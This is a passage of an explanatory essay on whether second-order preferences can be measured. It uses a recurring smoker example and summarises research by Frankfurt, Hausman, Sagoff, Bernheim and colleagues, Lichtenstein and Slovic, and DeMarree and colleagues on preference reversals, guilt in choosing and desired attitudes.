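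Two smokers could therefore give identical scores throughout the table and still disagree about whether to change. If Maria says she would rather keep her preference, she may think little of a non-smoker's life, or she may expect to enjoy it enormously but refuse to judge by a standard she doesn't yet hold. To tell which reason she has, the interviewer would have to ask how the year looks to her now, then how she expects it would look afterwards, and only then whether she would take the pill.

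The timing of the interview matters too, because a person interviewed during a week of doubt could give the opposite answer to the one she would have given a month earlier. Suppose Maria now gives each worldview half the weight, so that abstaining scores 5 and smoking 3.5. Bernheim and colleagues prove that in cases like this one a person always does best by adopting one worldview completely. With λ = 0.5, adopting the non-smoker's worldview scores 6.5 and adopting the smoker's scores 4.75, so Maria would become a non-smoker. With the same λ, she kept the smoker's worldview when it had all the weight. She would change only if its weight were below about 82 per cent.

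The model has limits as a description of second-order preferences. Adding 8 to 2 makes sense only if both worldviews score on the same scale, and finding a common scale is much like comparing the happiness of two different people. Someone with λ = 0 would also accept any worldview with a high enough score, including one in which she was very happy sorting paper clips. Most people would hesitate to call that a preference they want to have. And in the simple version, Maria wants to change only because she expects the new life to suit her new self, whereas Lewis's addict disapproves of his desire by the standards he already has.

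### Is there anything separate to measure?

Some economists think one ranking is enough. In *A Methodological Assessment of Multiple Utility Frameworks*, Brennan (1989) calls the idea that a person can rank all her possible actions the "single utility assumption" and gives two reasons for its appeal. First, it is hard to understand what choosing would be if the chooser could not rank the options in some way. Second, economists can call an outcome efficient only if they can infer from people's choices what was best for them.

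Suppose we gave Maria two utility functions, one for her tastes and one for her values. The theory could then predict what she will buy only if she weighs the two against each other, and weighing them produces a single ranking.

In 1986, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni defended multiple utilities, arguing that people have at least two sources of value, pleasure and morality, and that neither reduces to the other. Bianchi and Muramatsu (2005), in *A Volta de Ulisses*, give the example of a man who buys fruit at the corner market and the next day risks his liberty and reputation to expose a fraud. An economist can fit both acts into one utility function by adding a preference for honesty. Bianchi and Muramatsu share the economist Robert Sugden's worry that this is ad hoc, because it lets the economist add a moral preference whenever the theory fails.

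Lutz (1993) replied to Brennan in *The Utility of Multiple Utility*, drawing on Frankfurt, Sen and Hirschman among others. In *The Futility of Multiple Utility*, Brennan (1993) conceded to Lutz that most economists assume stable preferences, but answered that nothing in a single-utility theory rules out a change of preference. He thought the assumption useful because it discourages economists from inventing a change of taste every time a prediction fails, though he admitted that this defence can turn into demagogy. He also accepted that models of efficiency may make no sense where preferences are likely to change, as with what people watch on television.

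That is a substantial concession, but it deals with only half of the problem. Maria wants to lose her preference while she still has it. A theory that allows preferences to change must also explain what this wanting is.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the most careful version of the single-ranking view. In a 2012 book that Ferreira discusses, he argues that a preference in economics is, and should be, a total subjective comparative evaluation. "Total" means that it takes into account everything the person considers relevant to the choice. On this view, if Maria prefers smoking to abstaining, she has already weighed her disapproval of her craving, along with the taste and the ten dollars.

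Hausman's main reason comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Suppose Maria and her sister promise each other to quit. An analyst who leaves Maria's guilt about breaking the promise out of her payoffs has described a different game from the one the sisters are playing and may predict the wrong result. Ferreira accepts this but points out that it requires only that preferences be total. Hausman also holds that preferences result from rational deliberation, which the argument does not require. Ferreira adds that some people cannot reduce their conflicting concerns to one ranking, because they have no rate at which to trade one concern against another.

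A simpler reply works even if Maria has only one ranking. If her disapproval is already in the total, the total still doesn't show how large it was, just as the price of a pack doesn't show how much of it is tax. A single ranking can also cover more than smoking and abstaining. Jeffrey's smoker needed only one complete ranking, of situations that combined what she did with what she preferred. If Maria has the same ranking, the shop's records are evidence of whether she would rather smoke or abstain while she still prefers smoking, but her second-order preference is between abstaining while preferring to abstain and smoking while preferring to smoke. So Brennan may well be right that nobody needs a second utility function, but that doesn't make the first one easy to measure.

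Ferreira proposes collecting people's judgments of their choices as well as the choices themselves. He calls a preference reflexive if the person identifies with it, which means roughly that she endorses it or wants it to be her will. A choice between two options is reflexive if, looking back, she identifies with what she chose at least as much as with the alternative, and it is a mistake if she identifies more with the alternative. Someone who buys an ice cream on impulse and ruins his diet has not made a mistake in this sense if he later decides that the diet never reflected who he wanted to be. Ferreira also asks people to rank their past choices by how much they care about them, since a person may disown a purchase without caring much about it.

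The extra information can change an economist's conclusions. For example, a woman who loved meat might become a vegetarian for ethical reasons and start choosing vegetables. Under a standard that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed earlier, her conflicting choices at different dates leave meat and vegetables unranked for her welfare. If she no longer identifies with her old choices, Ferreira thinks there is a case for setting them aside and counting vegetables as better for her. But people's views about which choices they identify with can also conflict over time. An adult who once wanted to be a poet may say that he identified with the ambition as a child but doesn't now. Ferreira suggests giving priority to the later view. That seems sensible in this case, but less so when the later view results from an addiction.

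### Third-order preferences and beyond

If Maria can have a preference about her preferences, she can also have a preference about that preference. Suppose her wish not to want cigarettes came from years of nagging by her mother, and she would rather be someone who smoked without fretting about it. She wants to smoke, wants not to want to, and wants to be rid of that second wish. This state of mind is probably quite common among people with strict parents.

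Logically, the series could continue. With three options there are 720 strict metarankings, and the number of ways to rank those has 1,747 digits. People have far fewer opinions than that. Maria has a third-order preference because of a particular complaint about her mother, and it is hard to think of a complaint that would give her a fifth-order one.

The regress need not prevent measurement, because an interviewer can record Maria's second-order preference without knowing her third-order one, just as the shop records her first-order preference without knowing her second-order one. It becomes a problem when someone claims that the second-order preference is what Maria really stands for, because her view of her mother's influence is then relevant. Watson raised this objection to Frankfurt. If a desire is fully a person's own only when she has a higher-order desire in favour of it, then the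 second-order desire seems to require a third-order one, and so on.

Frankfurt tried more than one way of stopping the series. In the 1980s, according to Ferreira, he held that a person identifies with a desire when she is wholehearted about it, meaning that she has made up her mind and judges that she doesn't need to consult any higher-order preference. By 1992 he thought it was enough for her to be satisfied with her higher-order desire, in the sense of having no interest in changing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed in 1996 that a person identifies with a desire when she decides to treat it as a reason in her planning and is satisfied with that decision.

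These answers suggest different measurements. An interviewer can ask Maria whether she has made up her mind. Satisfaction is harder to measure, because for Frankfurt it is a state in which that question doesn't arise, and asking Maria about it raises the question. Bratman's test provides more evidence. If Maria books a hotel room with a balcony so that she can smoke on holiday, she is treating her desire for cigarettes as a reason, whatever she told the interviewer outside the shop. But she may have booked it only because she expects to give in to the desire.

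## What an ordinary preference question records when a person's wants conflict

Most surveys ask how much people like something, which of two things they would choose or what they would pay. They don't ask about second-order preferences, but those preferences can still affect the answers. Suppose an interviewer asks Anna and Maria how much they want their morning cigarette, on a scale from 0 to 10, and both say 5. Anna wants it moderately. Maria's desire is about 9, but she would like it to be about 1, and she has settled on a number in between.

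We can write Maria's answer as a weighted average:

answer = w × 9 + (1 − w) × 1

Here w is the weight she gives to what she wants, and 1 − w is the weight she gives to what she wants to want. With w = 0.5 she says 5. The interviewer hears only the 5 and can't work out three unknown numbers from it. Interviewing more smokers wouldn't help, because each answer adds three more unknowns. The weight can also change with the setting. Even if she isn't trying to please anyone, Maria might say 8 in the shop (w = 0.875) and 3 in a clinic (w = 0.25), where she sees posters of lungs and thinks of the person she would like to be.

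### Choosing cake and being given it

Questions about choices have a further problem, because choosing can itself be pleasant or unpleasant. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) study people who feel guilty or proud about what they pick. Suppose Maria is at a birthday party. A slice of cake is worth 10 to her if the host hands it to her. If she has to choose it from a table that also has fruit on it, guilt lowers its value to her by 4, to 6. The fruit is worth 7 to her either way.

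Maria takes the fruit, because 7 is more than 6. A host who watched her might conclude that she likes fruit better and give her fruit next year, so she would get 7 when she could have had 10.

Bernheim and colleagues give a simple formula for cases like this:

U(X, x) = u(x) − [max v(y) − v(x)]

X is the menu, x is what she takes from it, and u(x) is how much she would like to have it. The function v scores how virtuous each option is, and max v(y) is the score of the most virtuous option on the menu. If fruit scores 4 and cake 0, choosing the cake is worth 10 − (4 − 0) = 6 and choosing the fruit is worth 7 − (4 − 4) = 7. If there is only cake, nothing on the menu is more virtuous, so there is no penalty and choosing the cake is worth the full 10. Ji's model had a similar reference term, but its agent cared only about the act of choosing, not the cake.

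Anna feels no guilt about cake. It is worth 6 to her however she gets it, and fruit is worth 7, so she takes the fruit, as Maria does. Either woman would switch to cake if paid just over 1. Their choices are identical, but only Maria would be better off if the host handed her cake. Hirschman's buyer regretted the purchase after making it, whereas Maria avoids regret by not choosing the cake. Maria's guilt may come from a wish not to want cake, or just from a promise to her dentist.

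The host could ask Maria whether she would like someone else to decide. But if she asks for a person who will certainly bring cake, she has chosen cake, and the guilt may return. Bernheim and colleagues illustrate this with Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. She would love somebody else to give her all of it, but she will never choose that arrangement, since she would then be responsible for the outcome.

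Economists who study such arrangements usually assume that people have feelings only about the last choice in a series. If so, Norma could pick a selfish friend to decide for her and feel fine. Bernheim and colleagues prove that no one can test this assumption from choices alone, however many stages the choices have. An analyst can assign any values to the outcomes and still explain every choice by adjusting the feelings attached to the stages.

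Bernheim and colleagues therefore asked people about their feelings. In an online experiment, 2,740 participants split small sums with a partner, choosing, for example, between $2 each and $4 for themselves with nothing for the partner. In other rounds a computer picked the split. Participants rated seven feelings about each result, including guilt, pride and happiness. The researchers used people's choices to estimate how much weight participants gave to each feeling, then converted the totals into dollars.

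On average, participants valued an unequal split $1.03 more when the computer picked it than when they picked it themselves. For the more equal splits, the difference was $0.37. Participants' own choices therefore made the more equal split look better for them, relative to the unequal one, than it was when the computer picked. This exaggeration averaged $0.80 across all participants, which is large given that the most anyone could get from a split was $4.

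People also did better when the computer picked the equal splits, which is surprising because they were prouder of choosing a fair split than of receiving one. This was partly because the computer's screens didn't show what else had been possible. When they did, the difference for the more equal splits fell to 17 cents, too small to distinguish from zero, but the difference for the unequal ones was still 76 cents.

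Bernheim and colleagues also let some participants skip the decision in return for a fixed payment. Economists often treat the smallest payment people would accept to skip a decision as the value of facing it. By that measure, facing the choice between $2 each and $4 for oneself was worth $4.11. When participants could not opt out, the estimate based on their feelings was $5.01. People felt bad about opting out, and being able to do so also made the other options less attractive.

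Adding an option can even reverse a choice. *A Model of Justification* (2020) discusses a simplified version of an earlier study of donations to a university. A person who can give a small donation or nothing gives the small donation. If he can also give a large donation, he gives nothing. One explanation is that he wants to keep his money but will pay a little to look generous. When a large donation is possible, the small one no longer looks generous, and the large one costs more than he is willing to pay. An interviewer who saw only the first choice would record a preference for giving.

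### Prices for things that people value on principle

Bernheim and colleagues assume that what people ultimately want is to have certain feelings. The philosopher Mark Sagoff, in *Environmental Economics an Epitaph*, thinks this kind of assumption leads economists to misunderstand moral commitments. Economists estimate the value of whales or forests partly by asking people how much they would pay to protect them. They interpret the answers as what people would pay for the warm feeling of having helped, although, as Sagoff points out, that isn't what they asked.

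Sagoff thinks they do this because they can't leave moral commitments out, since people usually argue about environmental policy in terms of what is good for the community. But they can't include them either, because they count a satisfied preference as a benefit to the person who has it, and people don't hold moral commitments for their own benefit. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Price, Principle and the Environment* gives the example of old-growth forests. If Sagoff thinks it is bad to cut them down, he prefers that nobody does, but not because the forests benefit him. Under standard welfare economics, he is still worse off by definition when they are cut down.

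Suppose a man says he would pay $50 a year to keep an old forest standing. He would pay $10 for the walks and $40 because he thinks felling it would be wrong. The $50 is a correct measure of what he would give up. Hausman, who counts everything a person considers relevant as part of a preference, could also accept it as a measure of the man's preference. But if an analyst adds up such answers to calculate how much better off people are with the forest, the $40 doesn't belong in the total. Recording only the price also treats his value as a taste, in Hirschman's sense. If someone persuades him that felling is harmless, he will no longer be willing to pay the $40, though he will enjoy the walks as much as before.

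Sagoff separates what people want as consumers from what they want as citizens. In a passage from his 1988 book that *Environmental Ethics* reproduces, he says he bribed a judge to fix his traffic tickets and then helped vote the judge out of office. He says he also speeds on the highway but wants the police to stop people from speeding. Keat, in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, explains that Sagoff thinks people should make environmental decisions as citizens, by debating the good of the community. In his view, the citizens' tolerance and willingness to listen make such a debate rational, and no formula can replace it.

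A driver who wants the police to enforce the speed limit has a preference about traffic, not a second-order preference, since he could want this and still be happy with his own taste for speed. But measuring his preference raises a similar problem. If asked how much he would pay for stricter enforcement, he has to combine his dislike of being fined with his opinion of the law, and the analyst gets a single figure. Sagoff would probably resist comparing the two kinds of preference, since he lists second-order preferences among the devices that economists invent to rescue their theory when people don't behave as it predicts.

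Some people refuse to give a figure. Researchers call a refusal, or a price of zero given in protest, a protest answer, and they have to decide what to do with it. Take an invented survey of 100 households. Sixty would pay an average of $20 for the forest, 15 would pay nothing because they don't care about it, and 25 refuse to answer. If the researchers drop the refusals, the average is

(60 × $20) / 75 = $16.

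If they count the refusals as zeros, the average is

(60 × $20) / 100 = $12.

Neither figure represents a household that refused because it cares too much about the forest to put a price on it. Researchers should ask people why they refused, because the reasons vary. Someone who thinks the logging company should pay, or who doesn't trust the government with the money, may not object to pricing forests.

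Second-order preferences can also lead people to say they would pay nothing for something they do buy. If an interviewer asks Maria for the most she would pay for a pack of cigarettes, the accurate answer is just under fifteen dollars. But she might say "Nothing" because she would like to be someone who wouldn't pay for them, and the interviewer would then record her as a non-smoker.

### Answers that depend on the question

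The people in the examples so far have had definite preferences that the question fails to separate. Sometimes, though, people may not have a definite preference until somebody asks. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed 173 students several pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The average winnings were $3.95 for the safer bet and $3.94 for the riskier one.

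The students first chose between the bets in each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73 per cent) set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair from which they had chosen the safer one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. If the students had used a single ranking of the bets both times, they should have set the higher price on the bet they chose. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars makes people pay more attention to the largest amount they could win.

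The order of the questions can matter too. Kopsacheilis and Goerg (2023), in *Order Effects in Eliciting Preferences*, ran three online studies with 1,000 people each. Participants rated their own altruism, patience and willingness to take risks, and did tasks with money that tested the same traits. Half of them rated each trait before doing its task, and the other half did the task first.

In the second study, the money was real for one participant in twenty, and the altruism task was to divide £10 between oneself and a charity. People who began with the task gave an average of £3.18. Those who first rated their willingness to share gave £3.93, or 24 per cent more. Ratings were also higher when given before the task (0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1) than after it (0.65).

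The order didn't change how much risk people took in the tasks in any of the three studies. It changed how patiently they chose when the money was imaginary, but not significantly when the money was real. Kopsacheilis and Goerg suggest that people like to think of themselves as altruistic and that rating themselves makes them consider what is right.

If so, the rating may prompt people to consider who they would like to be when they decide about money, and a second-order preference would then explain part of the extra 75p. But the same result would follow if people just wanted their two answers to match. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody asked participants whether they wished to be more generous than they were.

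Some of the disagreement between ratings and tasks comes from vague questions. In the second study, people's ratings of their patience agreed better with their choices when they did the task first, with a correlation of 0.49 rather than 0.28. When Kopsacheilis and Goerg reworded the rating question in the third study to be explicitly about money, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.38, and the order no longer made a significant difference. With the original wording, some people had probably been thinking of diets or exams.

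### Why this is not Hirschman's problem

Hirschman described people who have a preference and another preference about it. Lichtenstein and Slovic ask whether people have even the first. Either problem can occur without the other. Most of the students reversed their preferences, though presumably few of them wished they were the sort of person who preferred the other bet. Maria could rank smoking above abstaining under every wording and in every order, and still wish she didn't prefer it.

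The interviewer can learn something new by asking Maria a second question, about what she would like to want, but asking the students a third question about the bets might only produce a third ranking.

These experiments therefore support the claim that preferences are unmeasurable better than Hirschman does, but they support only a limited version of it. The two bets differed by one cent in average winnings, so it isn't surprising that changing the question reversed some people's preferences. No one would expect many reversals between winning $4 and winning $400. Preferences between close options may be too weak or unsettled to measure, but other preferences stay the same under any reasonable way of asking.

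### Looking for the true preference

Many economists hope to recover a person's "true" preference by removing the effect of mistakes. The economist Woodford describes one way to do this, by comparing the choices people make in different circumstances and finding those in which they choose without distortion. His example is a study of energy-saving light bulbs by Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky. If shoppers pick a different bulb once they know what each one costs to run, it seems reasonable to trust the better-informed choice.

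Critics call this preference purification. In *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) argue that it relies on principles that can conflict. One, which they call consumer sovereignty, is that whatever a person chooses in a given context is better for them there. Another is that what is better for someone doesn't depend on irrelevant features of the context, such as the wording. Both principles hold if people always choose the same way, but suppose someone chooses A over B under one wording and B over A under another. Consumer sovereignty implies that A is better under the first wording and B under the second, while the other principle implies that the same option is better under both. An economist has to give up one principle before inferring anything about welfare.

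In a well-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of 152 participants, 72 per cent chose a programme that would certainly save 200 people over a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another 155 participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22 per cent chose the one under which 400 people would certainly die. The wording clearly affected people's choices, but it is much harder to say which wording distorted them. To decide that, an economist would already have to know how cautious people ought to be.

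Economists have dealt with the conflict in different ways. Suppose a friend offers Maria a cigarette at midnight, to smoke the next morning, and she turns it down, but at eight that morning she accepts one. Here is how four of the approaches that Lecouteux and Mitrouchev discuss would probably judge which choice is better for her.

| Approach | Which choice is better for Maria |
|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | Neither, unless there is evidence that she misunderstood one of them |
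| Thaler and Sunstein | The one she makes without bias, perhaps at midnight |
| Sugden | Each one at the time she makes it |
| Kahneman | The one that leads to the more pleasant experiences |

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev think that judgements of welfare should ultimately depend on people's choices, so they reject Kahneman's approach. But they doubt that every choice deserves the same trust, and give addiction as an example. They argue against Thaler and Sunstein that a person freed from all bias might still choose differently in different contexts. Someone with no settled view about two options may be content for their choice to depend on the context.

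Maria's case shows another limit of purification. A shopper who doesn't know what a bulb costs to run is missing a fact, but Maria already knows what smoking does to her. Even if we corrected every mistake she makes about cigarettes, she might still prefer to smoke and wish she didn't. We would then have recorded a better-informed first-order preference, but not her second-order preference.

Even a correctly identified true preference may be a poor guide to what would be good for someone. *A Model of Justification* uses "true preference" to mean what people would choose if they didn't have to justify themselves, but warns that a policymaker who forces that choice on them could make them worse off.

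### Asking at both levels

An analyst can learn more without deciding which preference is the true one, by asking about both levels and comparing what people choose with what they receive. At a large party, the host could pick half the guests at random, let them choose between cake and fruit, and serve cake to the rest. Everyone rates how good it is to have the cake, and guests who chose fruit also rate how good it would have been to choose cake. Bernheim and colleagues asked about rejected options in the same way. That question matters here because the guests who feel guiltiest will mostly take the fruit. The host also asks all the guests whether they would rather not want cake, preferably a week earlier so that one answer affects the other less.

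Suppose the average ratings are as follows.

| Guests | Cake when served | Cake when chosen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rather not want cake | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Are content to want it | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Both groups rate the cake lower when they have to choose it, perhaps because people don't like to be seen taking the biggest slice. The drop is 3 points larger for the conflicted guests, which is some evidence that their second-order preference lowers the value of cake when they have to choose it. This isn't conclusive, because the groups may differ in other ways, such as how many guests are on a diet. But a host who had only asked the choosers to rate the cake would have concluded that the conflicted guests liked it less, when in fact they liked it more.

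Being given something can stir feelings that choosing it doesn't, especially when an authority imposes it. In 2025 Bernheim and colleagues asked 482 people about raising the early-withdrawal penalty on a retirement account from 10 to 30 per cent. If they could choose the higher penalty for themselves, 44.0 per cent said it would make them better off. If the government imposed it, only 19.3 per cent did, and people expected to be much angrier. People valued the same measure more when they chose it, the opposite of what happened when the computer split the money.

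It is therefore better to compare choosing with chance than with compulsion. In another of their surveys, people imagined either knowing that a charity collector was at the door and deciding not to answer, or being out and seeing the collector later on a doorbell camera. The charity got nothing either way, but among people inclined to give, those who imagined ignoring the bell expected to feel guiltier by more than 30 per cent of the length of the scale.

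## Asking people which preferences they would like to have

The host at the party asked guests whether they would rather not want cake, and relied on their answers. Psychologists have asked similar questions about exercise, politicians and coffee, though they usually speak of attitudes rather than preferences. An attitude is how favourably someone views a thing, and a desired attitude is how favourably they would like to view it.

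### Scoring the answers

DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues (2014), in *Wanting other attitudes*, asked 105 students at Ohio State University about ten topics, including abortion, exercise, Walmart and the students themselves. For each topic, the students marked the attitude they actually had, the one they would ideally like to have and the one they felt they ought to have. Each scale ran from −4 (negative) to +4 (positive). The researchers averaged the ideal and ought answers to get the desired attitude, then measured how far it was from the actual one:

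gap = |actual − (ideal + ought) / 2|

Suppose Maria marks smoking at +3, with an ideal of −2 and an ought of −4. Her desired attitude is −3 and her gap is 6.

The students had a gap in 53 per cent of their ratings, and the average gap over all ratings was 1.02 points. Gaps were most common in their attitudes to themselves (67 per cent) and least common in their attitudes to exercise (39 per cent). Almost everyone who wanted a different attitude to themselves wanted a better one. Of the students with a gap in their attitude to Walmart, 70 per cent wanted to like it less.

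The formula can miss a conflict. A man might be neutral about gambling (0), but would love to enjoy it (+3) and feel he ought to hate it (−3). His ideal and ought answers average 0, so his gap is 0, the same as that of someone content with his attitude. DeMarree and colleagues warn against averaging when the two answers differ in direction.

A gap is also not yet a second-order preference, because a rating of smoking alone doesn't compare smoking with anything. The interviewer has to ask about abstaining as well. Maria's answers below are invented for illustration.

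| | Actual | Desired |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | +3 | −3 |
| Abstaining | +1 | +3 |

She rates smoking above abstaining but wants to prefer abstaining, like the smoker in Jeffrey's example. If she wanted only to lower her rating of smoking to +2 and keep her rating of abstaining the same, the gap between her actual and desired ratings would be 1, but she would still want to prefer smoking.

Many of the students' gaps were probably of this milder kind. In 62 per cent of them, the desired attitude was on the same side of zero as the actual one. In the other 38 per cent, or about one in five of all ratings (0.53 × 0.38 ≈ 0.20), the student wanted to change sides or to move to or from neutral.

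Researchers can also ask in two steps. People rate exercise, then say whether they would like a different attitude to it and, if so, how much more positive or negative. Asked this way, 50 per cent of 133 Stanford students wanted a different attitude, but only 29 per cent did in a later Stanford sample of students and staff. So a single survey is a poor guide to how common such wishes are, even for one topic at one university.

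The two versions don't agree well with each other either. In *On the pursuit of desired attitudes* (DeMarree, Clark and colleagues, 2017), 105 Ohio students answered both. In the two-step version, their ratings of their actual attitudes already leaned towards their ideal ones. Maria did the same when she rated her desire for a cigarette 5, although it was 9 and she wanted it to be 1. If the interviewer now asks how much lower she would like it to be, she will say four points instead of the real gap of eight. Asking for the actual and ideal attitudes side by side makes it clearer that the first rating should leave out what people wish they felt.

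### What the gap predicts

If the gap measures a real conflict, people with large gaps should feel torn. DeMarree and colleagues asked students how much indecision, confusion and conflict they felt about each topic. People can also feel torn just because they see two sides to something, so the researchers separately asked how positive and how negative the students' reactions were. Across the ten topics, these mixed reactions explained 26 per cent of the variation in how torn the students felt. Adding the gap raised this to 32 per cent.

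In a study of attitudes to safe sex, 122 students also estimated the attitude of their current or most recent partner. Students who thought their partner's attitude differed from their own felt more torn. The gap between students' actual and desired attitudes was still related to how torn they felt after the researchers controlled for this difference.

The evidence is weaker for topics on which nearly everyone wants the same attitude. If everyone would like to rate exercise at 9 out of 9, then

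gap = 9 − actual rating,

and the question about the desired attitude adds nothing to the first answer. In the later Stanford sample, where almost everyone with a gap wanted to like exercise more, the gap no longer predicted feeling torn once the analysis included people's actual attitudes. It still did in a study of 288 students' attitudes to abortion, on which people's wishes differed more.

Desired attitudes also predict what people want to read. The Ohio students rated their interest in articles for and against each topic. Each extra point on the ideal scale raised their interest in favourable articles, relative to unfavourable ones, by 0.38 points, compared with only 0.18 for each extra point on the actual scale. A student who disliked exercise but wished she liked it would therefore lean towards articles that praised it. Neither the ought answers nor the desired attitudes from the two-step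 version improved the prediction.

In another study, 163 students at the University at Buffalo read about two pieces of research on murder rates. One concluded that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Students who wanted to be more favourable to the death penalty found the first conclusion more credible, but only if they said they were strongly committed to their desired attitude. This is evidence that the strength of the wish matters. But the actual and desired attitudes had a correlation of 0.84, so few students had two attitudes that were far apart.

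Averaging ideal and ought answers can hide how they relate to what people expect to do, as well as to what they feel. When 112 students rated McDonald's, those with a more favourable ideal attitude expected to eat there more often, even allowing for their actual attitude. Those who felt they ought to like it more expected to eat there less often. The average of the two answers did not reliably predict how often students expected to eat there. Asking only what attitude people "would like" to have seems to get closer to the ideal. When DeMarree and colleagues asked this about capital punishment, the answers followed people's ideals more closely than their sense of what they ought to think, though they reflected both.

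Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues (2023), in *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change*, tested whether people's attitudes later move towards the ones they want. Students read an interview with a fictitious politician and rated her. The researchers then told them that her politics either matched or clashed with their own, and asked for their actual and desired attitudes to her. The students then reread and reflected on their earlier thoughts about her, and rated her again. Their attitudes had shifted in the direction they had wanted, although they had learned nothing new in between. The researchers used a different rating scale each time so that the students wouldn't just repeat their earlier answers.

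That is encouraging for the question, but the students had known of the politician for only a few minutes. Maria, by contrast, has wanted to lose her taste for cigarettes for years. The University at Buffalo's *Motivated Attitude Change* notes that gaps between the attitudes people have and the ones they want often persist.

### Answers people would rather not have used

A researcher can ask people which of their own answers to ignore, instead of asking what they would like to prefer. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) gave 639 people 50 pairs of gambles. The winnings depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb. For example, one gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise.

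Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same or choose "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". The researchers estimated each person's tastes from the rankings, leaving out the "don't know" answers, and used the estimate to pick a gamble for that person from a new pair. Participants knew this, and some of them received the winnings, so they had a reason to rank the gambles carefully and to say they didn't know when they weren't sure.

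About 39 per cent of participants used the option at least once, but it made up only about 3 per cent of all answers. When the same people had to choose one gamble from every pair, they contradicted 14 per cent of the clear preferences they expressed when free to skip, so some of them were presumably less sure than they realised.

Nielsen and Rigotti describe the "I don't know" option as a way for people to say which choices they don't want anyone to use to infer their preferences. Of those who used it, 75 per cent explained that they hadn't known which gamble they preferred. They were reporting that a first-order preference was missing or unclear, and had no complaint about the preferences they did have, so they weren't expressing a second-order preference, even though the description sounds like one. Maria knows that she prefers smoking to abstaining, so she would have no reason to choose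 "I don't know".

A small change would bring the method closer to Maria's case. Suppose an assistant will do her shopping next month based on what she chooses today, and she can cross out any choice she doesn't want it to learn from. If she buys cigarettes today and crosses them out, she has separated what she chooses from what she wants others to act on. She would still need to give a reason, because she might be disowning her preference or just not want the assistant to know that she smokes.

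### Which way the answers err

Smokers know which answer doctors approve of. How this affects the gap between their two answers depends on which one they adjust, as these invented ratings of smoking show.

| Smoker | Actual | Desired | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, answering honestly | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Anna, giving a respectable wish | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| Maria, answering honestly | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| Maria, playing down her liking | −1 | −3 | 2 |

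Anna's respectable wish makes her look exactly like Maria, and Maria's embarrassment hides most of her conflict. Social approval can also shrink the reported gap when the wish is disreputable. For example, a teetotaller who would love to enjoy whisky may not admit it.

DeMarree and colleagues showed how easily praise can change these answers. They asked 90 people about a tax on junk food, then told some of them that people with a different view tended to be independent thinkers who managed their lives well. The others heard the same praise for people who shared their view. The average gap between the attitude people had and the one they wanted was 1.61 points in the first group and 0.59 in the second. Some people may have come to want the more flattering attitude and others may only have said they did, but we can't distinguish them from the ratings.

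People may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. Asking for people's actual and desired attitudes one after the other suggests that the two should differ, which would widen the reported gap. DeMarree and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants that the two are the same for some people, but they accept that the problem may remain.

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) proposes a way to limit this uncertainty. Some participants are told that the researchers expect a high answer, and others that they expect a low one. If people tend to go along with such hints, and the hints are stronger than any in the original study, the answer people would have given without pressure lies between the two results.

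De Quidt and colleagues tested how hints about what researchers expect affect people's answers. About 19,000 people took part, doing 11 standard tasks such as dividing money or taking risks. Mild hints moved the average answers apart by 0.13 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. When the researchers said that participants would be doing them a favour by answering a certain way, the figure rose to 0.6. De Quidt and colleagues conclude that people's guesses about the researcher's aims probably have modest effects in typical experiments. Questions about what people wish they wanted could be more sensitive to such guesses, since it is easier to change a stated wish than to give away money.

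An interviewer could use the same method with smokers. Suppose the average gap is 3.2 among those who hear that most smokers wish they liked cigarettes less, and 2.6 among those who hear that most are content. Without any pressure from the interviewer, the average should be between 2.6 and 3.2. But this range allows only for smokers' guesses about what the interviewer expects. If the real average is 1.5, and a general wish to look respectable adds 1.4 in both groups, the range will not include the real average.

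Answers that cost nothing cause a different problem. Anyone with the slightest wish to change can report it, so more people will seem to want a new preference than would give anything up for it. People also have little reason to answer carefully, and careless answers widen the gap because the formula ignores its direction. Suppose a contented person's actual and desired attitudes are both +2, but each answer is equally likely to come out as 1, 2 or 3. The nine possible pairs of answers give a gap of 0 three times, 1 four times and 2 twice, so the average is

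(3 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 9 ≈ 0.89.

Two thirds of such people would appear to want a different attitude, and their average gap would be close to the 1.02 that the Ohio students reported. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because random errors would go equally often in both directions, and almost all the students who wanted a different attitude toward themselves wanted a more positive one. Carelessness might still explain some of the link with feeling torn, if people who feel torn answer less consistently.

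The best evidence that the two questions measure different things is a coffee taste test in which DeMarree and colleagues let 168 students order sugar and cream. Among students with the same desired attitude, those who liked coffee more ordered fewer additions, while among students with the same actual attitude, those who *wanted* to like it more ordered more, presumably to make it easier to drink. If the actual and desired ratings were two rough measures of one attitude, both should have predicted the same behaviour.

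However, the result depends on excluding the students who ordered more than five additions. With everyone included, neither effect was statistically significant at the usual level. Across all four studies in the 2017 paper, the correlation between desired attitudes and what people did, planned or thought was about 0.19 after allowing for their actual attitudes. A correlation of that size explains less than 4 per cent of the variation.

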